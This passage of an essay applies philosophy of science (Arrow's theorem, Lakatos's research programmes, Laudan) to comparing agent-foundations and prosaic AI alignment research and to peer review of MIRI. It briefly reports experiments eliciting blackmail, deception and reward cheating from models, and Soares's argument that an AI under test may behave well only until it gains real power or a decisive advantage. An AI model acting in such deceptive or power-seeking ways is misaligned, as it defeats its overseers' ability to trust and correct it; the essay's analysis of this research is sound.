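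Ranking by a single criterion avoids both problems, since a single ranking cannot be circular. But it makes that criterion a dictator. Okasha considers a moderate version, in which fit with the data decides and the other criteria only break ties. He finds it unattractive because data contain noise, and a theory that fits them perfectly may have fitted the noise too.

An alignment researcher could rank programmes solely by how relevant they are to AI systems far more capable than today's, on the grounds that those are the systems that could do irreversible harm. But estimates about systems nobody has built are very noisy, and under this rule a slight difference between two such estimates would outweigh large differences on every other criterion.

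### Too many rules, or none

Okasha points out that Kuhn denied only that there is a *unique* algorithm for choosing theories. On Kuhn's view, there are many acceptable rules, each with its own weights for the criteria, and no neutral way to choose between them. If Arrow's conditions are right, however, no rule is acceptable.

If too many rules meet the minimal conditions, a funder can look for further conditions to narrow them down, or accept that two reviewers who use different rules are both reasonable. Neither response helps if every rule fails a minimal condition.

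Scientists seem to choose rationally, so Okasha treats the theorem as a puzzle and looks for the assumption that fails. One possibility is that many choices involve only two options. Majority comparison works well for two, and Kuhn's examples tend to be pairs, such as oxygen against phlogiston. But climate scientists compare many models at once, and a funder of alignment research must consider at least three programmes.

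### Can every ranking occur?

Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, rejects the unrestricted-domain condition for theory choice. Voters can change their minds about a candidate, so an election rule has to handle any rankings they submit. A theory's fit also depends on what the data turn out to be, but if one theory is simpler than another, no experiment will reverse that. So a rule for choosing theories does not need to handle orders of simplicity that could never occur.

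Morreau uses a small formal model to show how much difference this makes. The model has seven theories and two criteria, fit and simplicity. Seven theories can be ordered in 47,293 ways if ties are allowed, so Arrow's condition requires a rule that can handle over 2.2 billion combinations of an order by fit and an order by simplicity. In the model, at most 511 of these combinations can arise, one for each possible set of data.

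In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha admitted that he had overlooked this. He replied that Arrow's condition is much stronger than the proof requires, and that economists have derived the same impossibility from many smaller sets of combinations. Nobody had shown that fixing the order of simplicity would always avoid it.

The economist John Weymark had partly answered the question for him. When there are two criteria, no ties are allowed and one criterion's order is fixed, some rules satisfy Arrow's other conditions. But among any three theories, a single criterion always decides at least one pair by itself. Morreau, too, accepts that some limits remain. He proved a variant of the theorem that requires only enough variety in how the criteria order *different* groups of theories, and found that his own model has enough.

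This escape seems less available for alignment programmes than for theories, because a programme can become more rigorous in a way that a finished proof can't. If prosaic researchers began proving guarantees about their training methods, their work would still be prosaic alignment. Okasha mentions David Hull's view that even a scientific theory is a lineage of ideas, held together by descent and able to change a good deal. That describes a research programme well, whether or not it is true of Copernicus's theory.

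Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, adds a practical reason to keep the condition. Scientists want one rule they can use in many situations, with different theories and criteria. A funder who expects to use the same rule every year must choose it before knowing how future applicants will compare.

### Scores in place of rankings

Okasha favours a way around Arrow's result that comes from the economist Amartya Sen. A ranking can put A ahead of B in rigour, but it doesn't show how far ahead A is, or whether A's lead in rigour is bigger than B's lead in relevance. Sen showed that Arrow's result depends largely on this missing information. To avoid the result, we need to know the size of the gaps on each criterion and also have some way to compare gaps on different criteria.

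Scope and accuracy can be compared without a shared unit. Suppose each has its own scale with a true zero, as length does, and no theory can score below zero. Then we can say that a theory has 10% less scope than its rival but is 15% more accurate. One way to rank theories using only such percentages is to multiply each theory's two scores together. If someone measures scope in units half the size, every product doubles and the order stays the same.

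Bayesians express belief in a theory as a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. They also multiply, scoring a theory by its probability before the evidence times the probability of that evidence if the theory is true. A theory that starts at 0.6 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.1 scores 0.06, so it loses to one that starts at 0.2 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.5, which scores 0.10. Ranking the theories on each criterion isn't enough to apply this rule, because changing the numbers can change the winner even when the rankings stay the same.

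In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Stegenga (2015) argues that scientists can rarely get such numbers. Statisticians can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters. But when biologists in the 1940s debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA, neither theory had parameters to count. It may make sense to say that Lavoisier's theory was more fruitful than Priestley's, but not that the gap between them was wider than the gap in fruitfulness between Aristotle's theory of motion and that of Nicole Oresme, a medieval scholar.

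Stegenga also asks where Kuhn's values fit in the Bayesian rule. If simplicity and the other values help determine a theory's starting probability, someone needs a rule for combining them, and Arrow's theorem applies to that rule too.

Okasha sees little real disagreement here, since he had only claimed that the escape works in some cases. He does correct Stegenga on one point. Two criteria can be comparable without sharing a scale, as the example of percentages shows. *Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?* supports the pessimists, arguing that scientists would have to draw implausibly fine distinctions between theories to avoid Arrow's result by scoring more finely.

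Stegenga's doubts apply more strongly to alignment. Nobody has a unit for how much a theorem bears on future AI, or can say what a 15% improvement would be. A funder could ask each researcher for the probability that a programme will make advanced AI safer, but researchers from different schools would give different numbers, for the same reasons they disagree now.

In Boyer-Kassem's framework, a scientist gives each theory a grade on each criterion, such as Very Good or Fair, using the same set of grades throughout. This requires less than a measurement, and grant reviewers already do it. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* also uses verbal assessments to avoid the impossibility. Boyer-Kassem shows that once scientists submit grades, infinitely many rules satisfy a set of conditions similar to Arrow's. This brings back Kuhn's problem that there are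 many acceptable rules rather than one, a conclusion Okasha had already reached using Sen's approach.

To choose among these rules, Boyer-Kassem adds a condition that limits the damage one mistaken grade can do. This leaves only Majority Judgment, which ranks theories by their middle grade. He imagines an astronomer at the turn of the seventeenth century who grades both Ptolemy's and Copernicus's systems Good for accuracy. For consistency, Ptolemy gets Good and Copernicus Bad. For simplicity, Ptolemy gets Fair and Copernicus Very Good. The middle grade is Good for both, and Ptolemy wins the tie-break because his grades are closer together. If the astronomer counts simplicity twice, Copernicus wins. So even with a single rule, the result depends on weights that the astronomer has to supply.

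A committee has a further decision to make. In another of Boyer-Kassem's examples, three scientists grade two theories as Good (G) or Fair (F) on three criteria of equal weight. Each cell gives the grades from scientists 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| Criterion | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| α | G, G, F | G, G, F |
| β | G, F, F | G, F, G |
| γ | F, G, F | F, F, F |

Suppose each scientist first grades each theory overall by taking the middle of his or her own three grades. The first theory gets Good, Good and Fair, and the second gets Good, Fair and Fair. The middle grades are Good for the first theory and Fair for the second, so the first wins. Suppose instead that the committee first agrees on a grade for each criterion by taking the middle of the scientists' grades. Now the first theory gets Good, Fair and Fair, and the second gets Good, Good and Fair, so the second wins.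 The scientists' original grades are the same in both cases, so a committee that chose its procedure after seeing them could choose the winner.

### Weights and scores

Suppose both schools agree to score programmes out of ten on the three criteria and take a weighted average. The scores below are invented. Programme A resembles agent foundations and programme B resembles prosaic alignment.

| Programme | Rigour | Bearing on today's systems | Bearing on far more capable systems |
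|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 4 |

A reviewer who cares most about far more capable systems might give them a weight of 0.6 and the other two criteria 0.2 each. A then wins:

$$A: 0.2 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 6 = 5.8$$

$$B: 0.2 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 8 + 0.6 \times 4 = 5.0$$

A reviewer who cares most about today's systems might give them the weight of 0.6 instead. B then wins 6.6 to 4.2. With rigour still at 0.2, the programmes tie when today's systems get 0.3 and far more capable ones get 0.5. Kuhn described this kind of disagreement. The reviewers accept the same criteria and scores, and neither has made a mistake.

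These scores are less exact than they look. Boyer-Kassem warns that when people turn grades into points, the points have only the meaning someone has stipulated. Suppose the future-minded reviewer lowers A's score for relevance to far more capable systems from 6 to 4.5. A and B still rank in the same order on every criterion, but B now wins overall by 5.0 to 4.9. I doubt anyone could justify giving a programme 6 rather than 4.5 for its relevance to systems that do not exist.

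Real schools would not agree on that score. Altair, who thinks powerful agents will differ from existing models in ways that matter, would presumably give agent foundations a high one. The anonymous reader who answered him expected such theories to fit the first powerful systems badly, and might give it a 2. With a 2 in that column, A drops to 3.4 under both sets of weights, so both reviewers would prefer B even if they still disagreed about whether to care more about the present or the future.

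The disputed score also matters far more to one reviewer than to the other. Under the weights that favour today's systems, B wins regardless of the scores in the last column, and would lead by 5.8 to 5.0 even if A scored 10 there and B scored 0. But A wins under the weights that favour far more capable systems only if it scores more than two-thirds of a point above B in that column. So the ranking of the reviewer who most wants to prepare for advanced AI depends on a small difference between two guesses.

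The two reviewers may also have the same priorities. Most alignment researchers work on the problem because they worry about very capable systems, and many who experiment on present models do so to learn about later ones. According to Okasha, the philosopher Ernan McMullin took a similar view of Kuhn's list. McMullin held that accuracy is an end in itself, and that the other values matter only as far as they are reliable signs of it.

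If the goal of alignment research is to bear on far more capable systems, then rigour and good results on today's models are both proxies for that goal. Researchers who give heavy weight to results on today's models believe that these models resemble later systems, and those who give heavy weight to rigour believe that proofs about idealised agents will carry over to real ones. These are factual beliefs, and some of them are presumably false. Finding out which would require comparing each programme's scores on the proxies with its real bearing on far more capable systems, which nobody can observe yet.

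## Can Lakatos's test of progress compare rival programmes?

Nobody can yet observe whether an alignment programme will make advanced AI safer, but anyone can compare what its researchers expected with what happened. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought such a record was the right basis for judging any body of research. He worked out his method around 1970 as a middle way between Kuhn and Karl Popper. Popper held that scientists should reject a theory once an observation refutes it, and Kuhn replied that they almost never do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), Lakatos also thought that competing programmes were normal in science, whereas Kuhn expected one paradigm to dominate. Alignment looks more like the science Lakatos described, because it has several competing programmes.

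### The hard core and its protective belt

To predict where Mars will appear tonight, an astronomer using Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation also needs the masses, positions and speeds of the sun and planets, and some assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light. Lakatos called the four laws the *hard core* of Newton's programme and the other assumptions its *protective belt*.

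Suppose Mars then turns up in the wrong place. Something in the combination must be false, but the observation doesn't show which part:

$$(\text{core and belt}) \Rightarrow \text{prediction}; \quad \text{not the prediction}; \quad \text{therefore not } (\text{core and belt})$$

When an observation conflicted with their theory, Newtonians followed a *negative heuristic*, which forbade them to blame the hard core, and a *positive heuristic*, a set of hints about what to change in the belt. If a planet was off course, the hint was to look for another body whose gravity might be pulling it, calculate where that body must be, and point a telescope there. If astronomers failed to see the stars shift as the earth went round the sun, it was to build better instruments. Each repair produced a new theory with the same hard core, and the whole series of theories was the research programme.

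Popper regarded some repairs of this kind as cheating, but Lakatos thought scientists could not do without them, because every programme faces contrary evidence from the start. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he pointed out that when Newton published his theory, astronomers already knew it got the moon's motion wrong. Einstein's theory of relativity met a respectable experimental refutation in the year it appeared. A strict follower of Popper would have dropped both theories on this evidence.

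### Halley's comet

If scientists may always protect the hard core, a bad programme can survive as easily as a good one. Lakatos therefore judged programmes by the changes scientists make to protect the core. A programme is *theoretically progressive* if each new theory predicts some fact that its predecessors did not and that nobody would otherwise have expected. It is *empirically progressive* if some of these predictions also come true. Lakatos called a programme progressive if it was both, and degenerating otherwise. A degenerating programme may make no new predictions, or it may make bold ones that keep failing.

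Lakatos's favourite example of a successful prediction was the return of Halley's comet. In Newton's day many people took comets for warnings from an angry God, and a little-known theory of Kepler's said they travelled in straight lines. Neither view gave anyone a reason to expect the same comet twice. Newton's theory implied that some comets move in long ellipses and come back. Edmond Halley calculated such an orbit for a comet he had observed and predicted its return. It reappeared in 1758, after both men had died.

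Lakatos oversimplified this story. He said that Halley had calculated the comet's return to the minute, but Halley gave only the approximate year. Shortly before the comet came into view, the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut worked out how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay it, and his date was still off by about a month. The true story supports Lakatos's point better than his own version does, because Clairaut changed the protective belt using only Newton's laws and gave astronomers a more precise prediction to check.

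Marxism was Lakatos's example of degeneration. Marxists had predicted that the working class would become ever poorer and that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised country. When living standards rose, they explained the rise with a theory of imperialism, and they found another explanation for why the revolution had come to backward Russia. Newtonians had protected their hard core just as stubbornly, but Lakatos complained that the Marxists made up each explanation after the event and never got a successful new prediction out of it.

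### What makes a prediction new?

Lakatos at first counted a fact as novel only if nobody knew it when scientists built the theory. By that definition, Einstein's general theory of relativity got no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, though physicists thought this counted heavily in its favour. The long axis of the orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory can explain, and astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein's theory gave the right figure.

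Lakatos accepted Elie Zahar's amendment that a known fact can still be novel for a programme if nobody designed the programme to explain it. Philosophers call this "use-novelty". Einstein, for example, had been working on different problems, and the figure for Mercury came out as a by-product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) notes that Zahar's wording was stricter, because it excluded any fact that belonged to the problem the theorist was trying to solve, even if the theorist never used it to build the theory.

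John Worrall developed the idea further. Many theories contain free parameters, numbers the theory leaves open for scientists to fill in from data. *Introduction Novel Predictions*, by Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz, summarises his view that the data used to fill in those numbers do not genuinely confirm the theory. In his view, confirmation has to come from other data that the completed theory predicts.

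Colin Howson gave a counterexample to the strongest form of this idea, which says that evidence never supports a hypothesis built to fit it. Suppose someone draws a ticket from an urn, puts it back, and repeats this many times. If 30% of the draws are black, they can reasonably conclude that about 30% of the tickets are black. The draws support this conclusion very well, even though it was built to fit them. The example works because we already have good reason to believe that every draw has the same chance of being black. Without such a background theory, a good fit may show only that the hypothesis was adjusted to match the data.

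Jarrett Leplin raised a different objection, that what a theorist knew or intended seems irrelevant to whether the theory is true. Alan Musgrave's definition avoids this problem by leaving out the theorist and counting a prediction as novel if the best rival theory does not also make it. This definition is the most useful for comparing programmes, since a prediction that both make gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

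The date of a prediction still matters in alignment, though. Anyone who can do the mathematics can check what general relativity implies about Mercury's orbit, whether Einstein did the calculation before or after the observation. Most alignment claims are in ordinary prose, and it is often unclear what they imply about a particular model. If a researcher wrote the implication down before anyone ran the experiment, we at least know that the result did not shape it.

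### A test that never says stop

Lakatos set no time limit for a programme to make progress. He said that new programmes might need decades before they predicted anything successfully, and that a degenerating programme could recover. Feyerabend asked what use it was, then, to judge a programme degenerating. If funders withdraw money from degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered. If nobody acts on the judgement, Lakatos's rules permit everything that Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes" permits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares judging without acting to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them.

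Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not giving advice. Scientists could honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, as long as they kept the record public and admitted which predictions had failed. This did not satisfy Feyerabend. He had sent Lakatos drafts of the argument over six years, but in the surviving letters Lakatos cheerfully threatens to demolish him without developing an answer.

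One of Lakatos's own collaborations shows why caution was sensible. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, applied the method to research on differences in IQ between groups. He judged that the programme explaining these differences by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence that later generations scored far higher than their parents and grandparents had. Heredity could not explain this rise, so the environmental programme took the lead, although a funder acting on Urbach's verdict would already have stopped supporting it.

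Feyerabend's dilemma is less severe for a funder who can reduce a programme's share of funding without ending the programme. A poor record would then be a reason to give less money, which the programme could earn back, but Lakatos gives no guidance on how much to cut.

The philosopher Larry Laudan proposed counting solved problems instead. He assessed "research traditions", families of theories that share assumptions about what exists and how to study it. A tradition gains credit for the problems its theories solve, even if the facts they explain are already known, and loses credit for the anomalies and conceptual difficulties they leave. According to von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, Laudan suggested that it is rational to pursue whichever tradition is currently making the fastest progress. Researchers can use this rule to choose what to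 work on, and it gives a young tradition a chance against an older one with more total credit. But von Eckardt criticises the rule, using the dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing as her main case.

Solved problems are hard to count and weigh. *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality* (1978), a commentary on Laudan, observes that his method requires both, and that on his account each research tradition sets its own problems and ranks their importance. MIRI would count logical induction as the solution to a major problem, and a prosaic team might not count it at all. Someone also has to decide where one problem ends and the next begins. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests could be one solved problem, or one for every kind of request. Laudan's method therefore needs the same disputed weights as a scoring formula. Lakatos's method has an advantage here, because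 people can usually agree more easily on whether a prediction came true than on how much a solution matters.

### The two hard cores

Nate Soares of MIRI set out the view behind agent foundations in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). He writes that without some science of artificial minds, humanity's prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI look "quite dim". He expects a sufficiently powerful AI to steer the world towards particular outcomes, but he does not expect training to determine which ones. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they ended up with complicated tastes, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted. He thinks a trained AI would similarly care about odd correlates of whatever its trainers rewarded. He argues that nobody would find this out safely by experiment, because the first system able to take over would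 also be the first real test.

Someone can hold this view without working on agent foundations. Soares considers interpretability research an important foundation for the science he wants. He also no longer believed that the science could be developed in time, and recommended that developers stop altogether.

*What just happened?* recounts how Christiano defended the prosaic programme against two kinds of critic. Some said that nobody could do meaningful work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. Others said that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible, which MIRI apparently took as a reason to try to build AGI itself on better foundations. More recently, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, told the newsletter Transformer that "we can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models". The programme's hard core is roughly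 that developers can keep a system safe by training it, testing it and fixing what goes wrong, and can keep doing so as AI improves. Few adherents claim that today's methods are already enough.

By itself, neither hard core implies anything definite about a particular language model. Like Newton's laws, each needs additional assumptions, and we can check these assumptions but not the hard core itself. They concern how fast AI will improve, what training puts into a model and what the first signs of trouble will look like.

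### What each side expected of language models

| Expectation | Who and when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI will go from weak to superhuman very fast | Yudkowsky, 2008 | Much slower so far |
| The rise will be gradual | Christiano, 2018 | Correct so far |
| AGI may need no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence | Christiano, 2016 | Existing methods have brought it much closer |
| AGI is about six years away | Leike, 2019 | Too early, on most accounts |
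| A strong enough language model will be able to discuss human values | Amodei, 2019 | Correct |
| The inside of a trained network is a mess of hacks and coincidences | Soares, 2023 | Partly known by then |
| Understanding networks will make AI more capable before it helps anyone align it | Soares, 2023 | Unclear |

The prosaic researchers have the better record, and they were right about things that their rivals denied or thought unlikely. But the table supports them less than it seems to, because their successes are mostly forecasts of how AI would develop, which are only weak evidence for a method of making it safe. Their prediction of a gradual rise also covers the whole path to superhuman AI, so a sudden jump later could still prove it wrong.

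Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, made the prediction closest to alignment itself. In 2019, when he was at OpenAI, he told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation with people about human values. It was not obvious then that anyone would build one. The best-known systems learned by trial and error in simulated worlds, as AlphaGo Zero had learned Go by playing millions of games against itself. Prominent AI researchers were debating whether an AI could ever understand what people value. Language models acquired much of that understanding from the human writing they trained on.

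Soares denies that GPT-4's good answers to moral questions are good news about alignment. He argues that they show it can predict what people would say or want to hear, and reveal little about what it would pursue. Nick Bostrom had drawn this distinction before the evidence existed, writing in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI might understand what its programmers meant and still pursue the goal they had given it. Soares's reply is therefore unlike the explanations that Lakatos accused Marxists of making up after the event. The success of language models doesn't refute the theory-first view, but it doesn't support it either, since nothing in that view led anyone to expect models that could discuss ethics so well.

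Whether Soares's own predictions count as novel depends heavily on the definition of novelty. He expected researchers who looked inside a language model to be horrified by what they found. Interpretability researchers had already found by 2021 that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so part of what he predicted was already known. He also expected alignment research to produce gains in capability first. *What just happened?* describes a case that fits. WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let models browse the internet, attracted researchers who hoped it would make models more honest, and OpenAI then built ChatGPT on much of the same code. But ChatGPT can't count in Soares's favour by Lakatos's first definition, because it came out in 2022, a year before he wrote. It might count by Zahar's definition if Soares had reached his view without thinking of such cases, but nobody else can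 check that.

Researchers have also found blackmail, deception and cheating in experiments designed to bring such behaviour out. Both schools can claim to have expected this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and others published in 2016, discussed systems that cheat to get their reward. By Musgrave's definition, a result that both schools expected does not favour one over the other.

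Prosaic researchers have also used untestable defences. They argued for advancing AI quickly partly to avoid "overhangs", stocks of unused resources that could cause a sudden leap later. Christiano argued that more investment in language models now would significantly slow progress later, because developers would already have made the easy improvements. Investment then rose enormously, and AI accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. *What just happened?* objects that defenders of the argument can always imagine an alternative history in which things went worse. Such a defence can fairly be called a degenerating repair, although the prosaic hard core can survive without the overhang argument.

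Lakatos asked researchers to keep the record public, and both the table and the field fall short of this. Amodei made his early case for scaling up neural networks in a long document that he never released. The evidence for Leike's forecast is one listener's memory of a talk to DeepMind's safety team. Apart from a few explicit commitments, such as Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, people are reconstructing these expectations after learning the outcomes, and they are more likely to remember the accurate ones.

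An agent foundations researcher could object to the comparison because the programme was never meant to predict how language models behave. Lakatos also had a way to judge programmes that predict no observations, which was to look at how their problems change. He applied it to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic that would show how far evidence supports a scientific theory. Carnap solved many of his problems, but each solution raised further technical questions, until he was writing about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos called this a degenerating problem-shift, in which researchers end up solving only problems that they themselves created. He did not object to a change of problem if the new one was more interesting than the old.

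Logical induction answers a question that MIRI had posed for itself, which is a warning sign by Lakatos's test. But any real reasoner has to decide what to believe before finishing a calculation, and MIRI did not invent that problem. A long series of theorems about difficulties that arise only within MIRI's own definitions would count against the programme. With Lakatos's test, a reviewer at least knows what to look for, but still has to judge which problems are interesting.

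### Optimism in early 2026

By early 2026 some researchers had concluded that alignment was easier than they had feared. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure assumed no further progress on alignment.

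Garriga-Alonso gave two main reasons. Models now understand human values fairly well because they learn from human writing, and developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. The second reason depends on no new model being able to seize a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thinks none will, because new models need enormous amounts of capital, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far improved smoothly from one to the next. This argument is a better protective belt than the overhang argument, because a sudden jump in ability during a single training run would be observable and would count against it.

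The optimists' evidence surprised many of the people who now rely on it. Dalrymple found current models better aligned than he had anticipated. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said that basic methods of scalable oversight, which use AI to help people supervise stronger AI, had worked better than he expected. Lakatos would give the prosaic programme little credit for results that its own researchers had not predicted, even though these include some of its best. Laudan would give the programme full credit, since he counts a solved problem whether or not anyone foresaw the solution.

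Most of the replies Transformer collected came from people who work on existing models. Leike said researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thought the crucial problem was overseeing systems smarter than people, a problem researchers had not yet faced. Greenblatt expected many methods to start failing once models became far more capable than any person. Amodei, who put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, thought trouble was especially likely as systems went from less powerful than humans to more powerful.

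Other replies were about how much effort governments and companies would put into safety. Greenblatt thought the risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% if governments coordinated and invested heavily in safety. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believed that safe AI was possible but that companies would not build it without regulation. Both views are compatible with everything Garriga-Alonso says about the technical problem.

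### Do weak systems tell us anything about strong ones?

Soares argues for setting aside good behaviour in today's models. Suppose a country is thinking of making Bob its dictator, and first makes him the pretend dictator of his town. Bob behaves well, but this shows very little, because the townspeople could still have beaten him up or refused him the real job. Once he commands an army, he has new options. An AI under test is like the pretend dictator, and its developers could predict what it would do with real power only if they had a good theory of its mind.

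Lakatos allowed researchers to protect their hard core, so it is no objection to this argument that it protects Soares's. Zahar's distinction between three ways in which a protective claim can be ad hoc helps to identify what might be wrong. The claim may have no new testable consequences, it may have some that nobody has confirmed, or it may not fit the spirit of the programme. Soares's claim fits its programme well, since MIRI wanted guarantees about unforeseen situations long before there were capable language models to explain away. Its weakness is the lack of testable consequences. A Newtonian who blamed an unseen planet could say where to look for it, but someone who says that the models are not powerful enough yet has given researchers nothing to check.

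There is also a question of consistency. If bad behaviour in weak systems is a warning about strong ones, good behaviour has to be at least slightly reassuring. Suppose someone thinks it 80% likely that training and testing will fail on very powerful AI. They expect today's models to misbehave seriously with a probability of 50% if that is so, and of 20% if it is not. By Bayes' rule, misbehaviour should raise their 80% to 91%:

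$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.2} \approx 0.91$$

If the models behave well, the same assumptions require them to go down to 71%:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 0.71$$

The two effects need not be the same size. Suppose they had put the probability of serious misbehaviour at this stage at only 5% and 2% in the two cases. Misbehaviour would still raise their confidence to 91%, but good behaviour would only lower it to about 79.5%. So it can be rational to treat a failure as alarming and a success as almost meaningless. But only someone who expected little misbehaviour at this stage can reason like that, and people who first claim to have expected little after seeing the results are doing what Lakatos complained about.

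Prosaic researchers have a similar problem. If they treat good behaviour as evidence that their methods work and bad behaviour as a chance to improve them, no result short of a catastrophe can count against the hard core. They could fix this by saying in advance which failures they wouldn't expect to be able to repair.

A commenter on Soares's essay defended learning by trial with the example of the Wright brothers. According to the commenter, the brothers flew one glider after another, found that much of the published aerodynamics was wrong and collected their own measurements. They solved control quickly once they had a glider good enough to practise on. This differs from the explanation people sometimes give, that the brothers succeeded because they worked out how to steer an aircraft before they gave it an engine. The example shows that some problems of control become solvable only when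 the machine is fairly capable. But the Wrights could crash a glider and build another, and the two schools disagree about whether AI developers will always have that chance.

Lakatos's method cannot settle this by itself, because it relies on a similar assumption. He thought that science aims at truth, and he criticised Popper for giving no reason to believe that theories which pass tests are closer to it. Lakatos said Popper needed a "whiff of inductivism", a principle that connects success in tests with truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lakatos needed one too. For alignment, the principle would be that a programme with a good record on present systems is more likely to succeed with later ones. Prosaic researchers can easily accept this, but Soares accepts it only for a programme whose record comes from understanding how the systems work. To that extent, a funder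 who ranks programmes by their predictions about language models has already sided with the prosaic researchers.

But Soares's own example suggests a test that his side could accept. Newton's mechanics made superb predictions, he writes, but would still fail anyone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. The only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as the one in Mercury's orbit. Physicists could tell that Einstein's theory was better without launching the payload, because it explained that anomaly and Newton's did not. Soares also describes what a real science of AI could do with existing systems. Its researchers could write small programs by hand for tasks that people previously knew only how to train a network to do, and they could identify a model's strange failures before anyone stumbled on them. He admits that no theory of cognition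 is close to predicting all the laboratory data, but a theory would not need to predict all of it. If it correctly predicted one strange failure that prosaic researchers had no reason to expect, even a sceptical funder would have a reason to take it seriously. Researchers could check the prediction on a model too weak to be dangerous.

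## How do reviewers judge work from a rival school?

Funders who cannot wait for a decisive prediction usually ask other researchers to review a school's work. The researchers who understand the work best tend to belong to that school, and outsiders may reject its assumptions before they start reading. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, faced this problem in 2016 when it reviewed MIRI's research on agent foundations to decide how much money to give. The case is unusually well documented because many of the reviews are public, as are MIRI's predictions about them.

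### Close reviewers and distant ones

Most journals ask reviewers to judge both a paper's soundness and its importance. *PLOS ONE* asks only about soundness, which ought to leave less room for schools to disagree. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, found that its reviewers still agreed very little on 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts. Their reliability score was 0.19, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Scores are usually between 0.10 and 0.40 at journals and funders that also ask about importance.

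Teplitskiy and colleagues also measured how close each reviewer was to a paper's authors through co-authorship. Someone who has written a paper with an author is one step away, that person's other co-authors are two steps away, and so on. For each step closer, reviewers gave about 0.11 points more on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept). Favours between friends could explain the higher scores from direct co-authors, but co-authors of co-authors also gave higher scores than people further away, and neither group had much to gain. The researchers conclude that scientists who work together tend to share views on disputed questions of theory and method, and so find each other's work more convincing. They had no independent measure of quality, so they could not tell whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too harsh.

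Closeness can also give reviewers useful knowledge, especially when they are judging a plan rather than a finished paper. In a 2017 study cited by Teplitskiy and colleagues, Li found that an applicant's chance of a grant from the US National Institutes of Health rose by 2.2% for each additional permanent panel member who had cited the applicant's work. These members may favour applicants who share their outlook, which the sociologists Travis and Collins called "cognitive particularism", but they may also know better whether the plan will work. In economics, Laband and Piette found that papers whose authors had a university in common with the editors received about four more citations on average. That suggests the editors used their connections to find good papers, although well-connected authors may attract more citations anyway.

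Other studies seem to contradict the *PLOS ONE* result, because they found that reviewers who know a subject well are harsher. Gallo and colleagues found this in 2016 among 1,044 reviewers of funding applications, who had rated their own expertise. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) reports only marginal evidence of the same effect, in a sample about a sixth of the size. People who apply to use ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile, rank one another's proposals. According to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022), they tended to give better than average ranks to proposals that were near their speciality but did not match it.

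These findings are consistent if expertise and allegiance have separate effects. Journal editors mostly choose reviewers who already know the topic, so closeness in the *PLOS ONE* data probably measured allegiance more than expertise. An expert notices flaws that a non-expert would miss, and a member of the same school may forgive flaws that an opponent would not. If so, the harshest reviewer would be an expert from a rival school, but none of these studies examined that combination directly.

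Reviewers may also use the same scale differently. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Among papers with an average score of about 5, the conference accepted 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful. Those topics are the extremes, and in 2026 the median gap between two topics at that score was about six percentage points. The conference's area chairs may have had good reasons for these differences, such as knowing that reviewers in one topic mark more strictly, but a reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether they did. A funder faces the same difficulty when it asks reviewers from different backgrounds whether some work is more or less promising than usual.

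### Who reviewed MIRI

MIRI gave Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered noteworthy. At the funder's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, since a larger grant would pay for more people like them. This also avoided older papers that Christiano might have co-written, which mattered because he was one of the review's four technical advisers. The others were Dario Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability.

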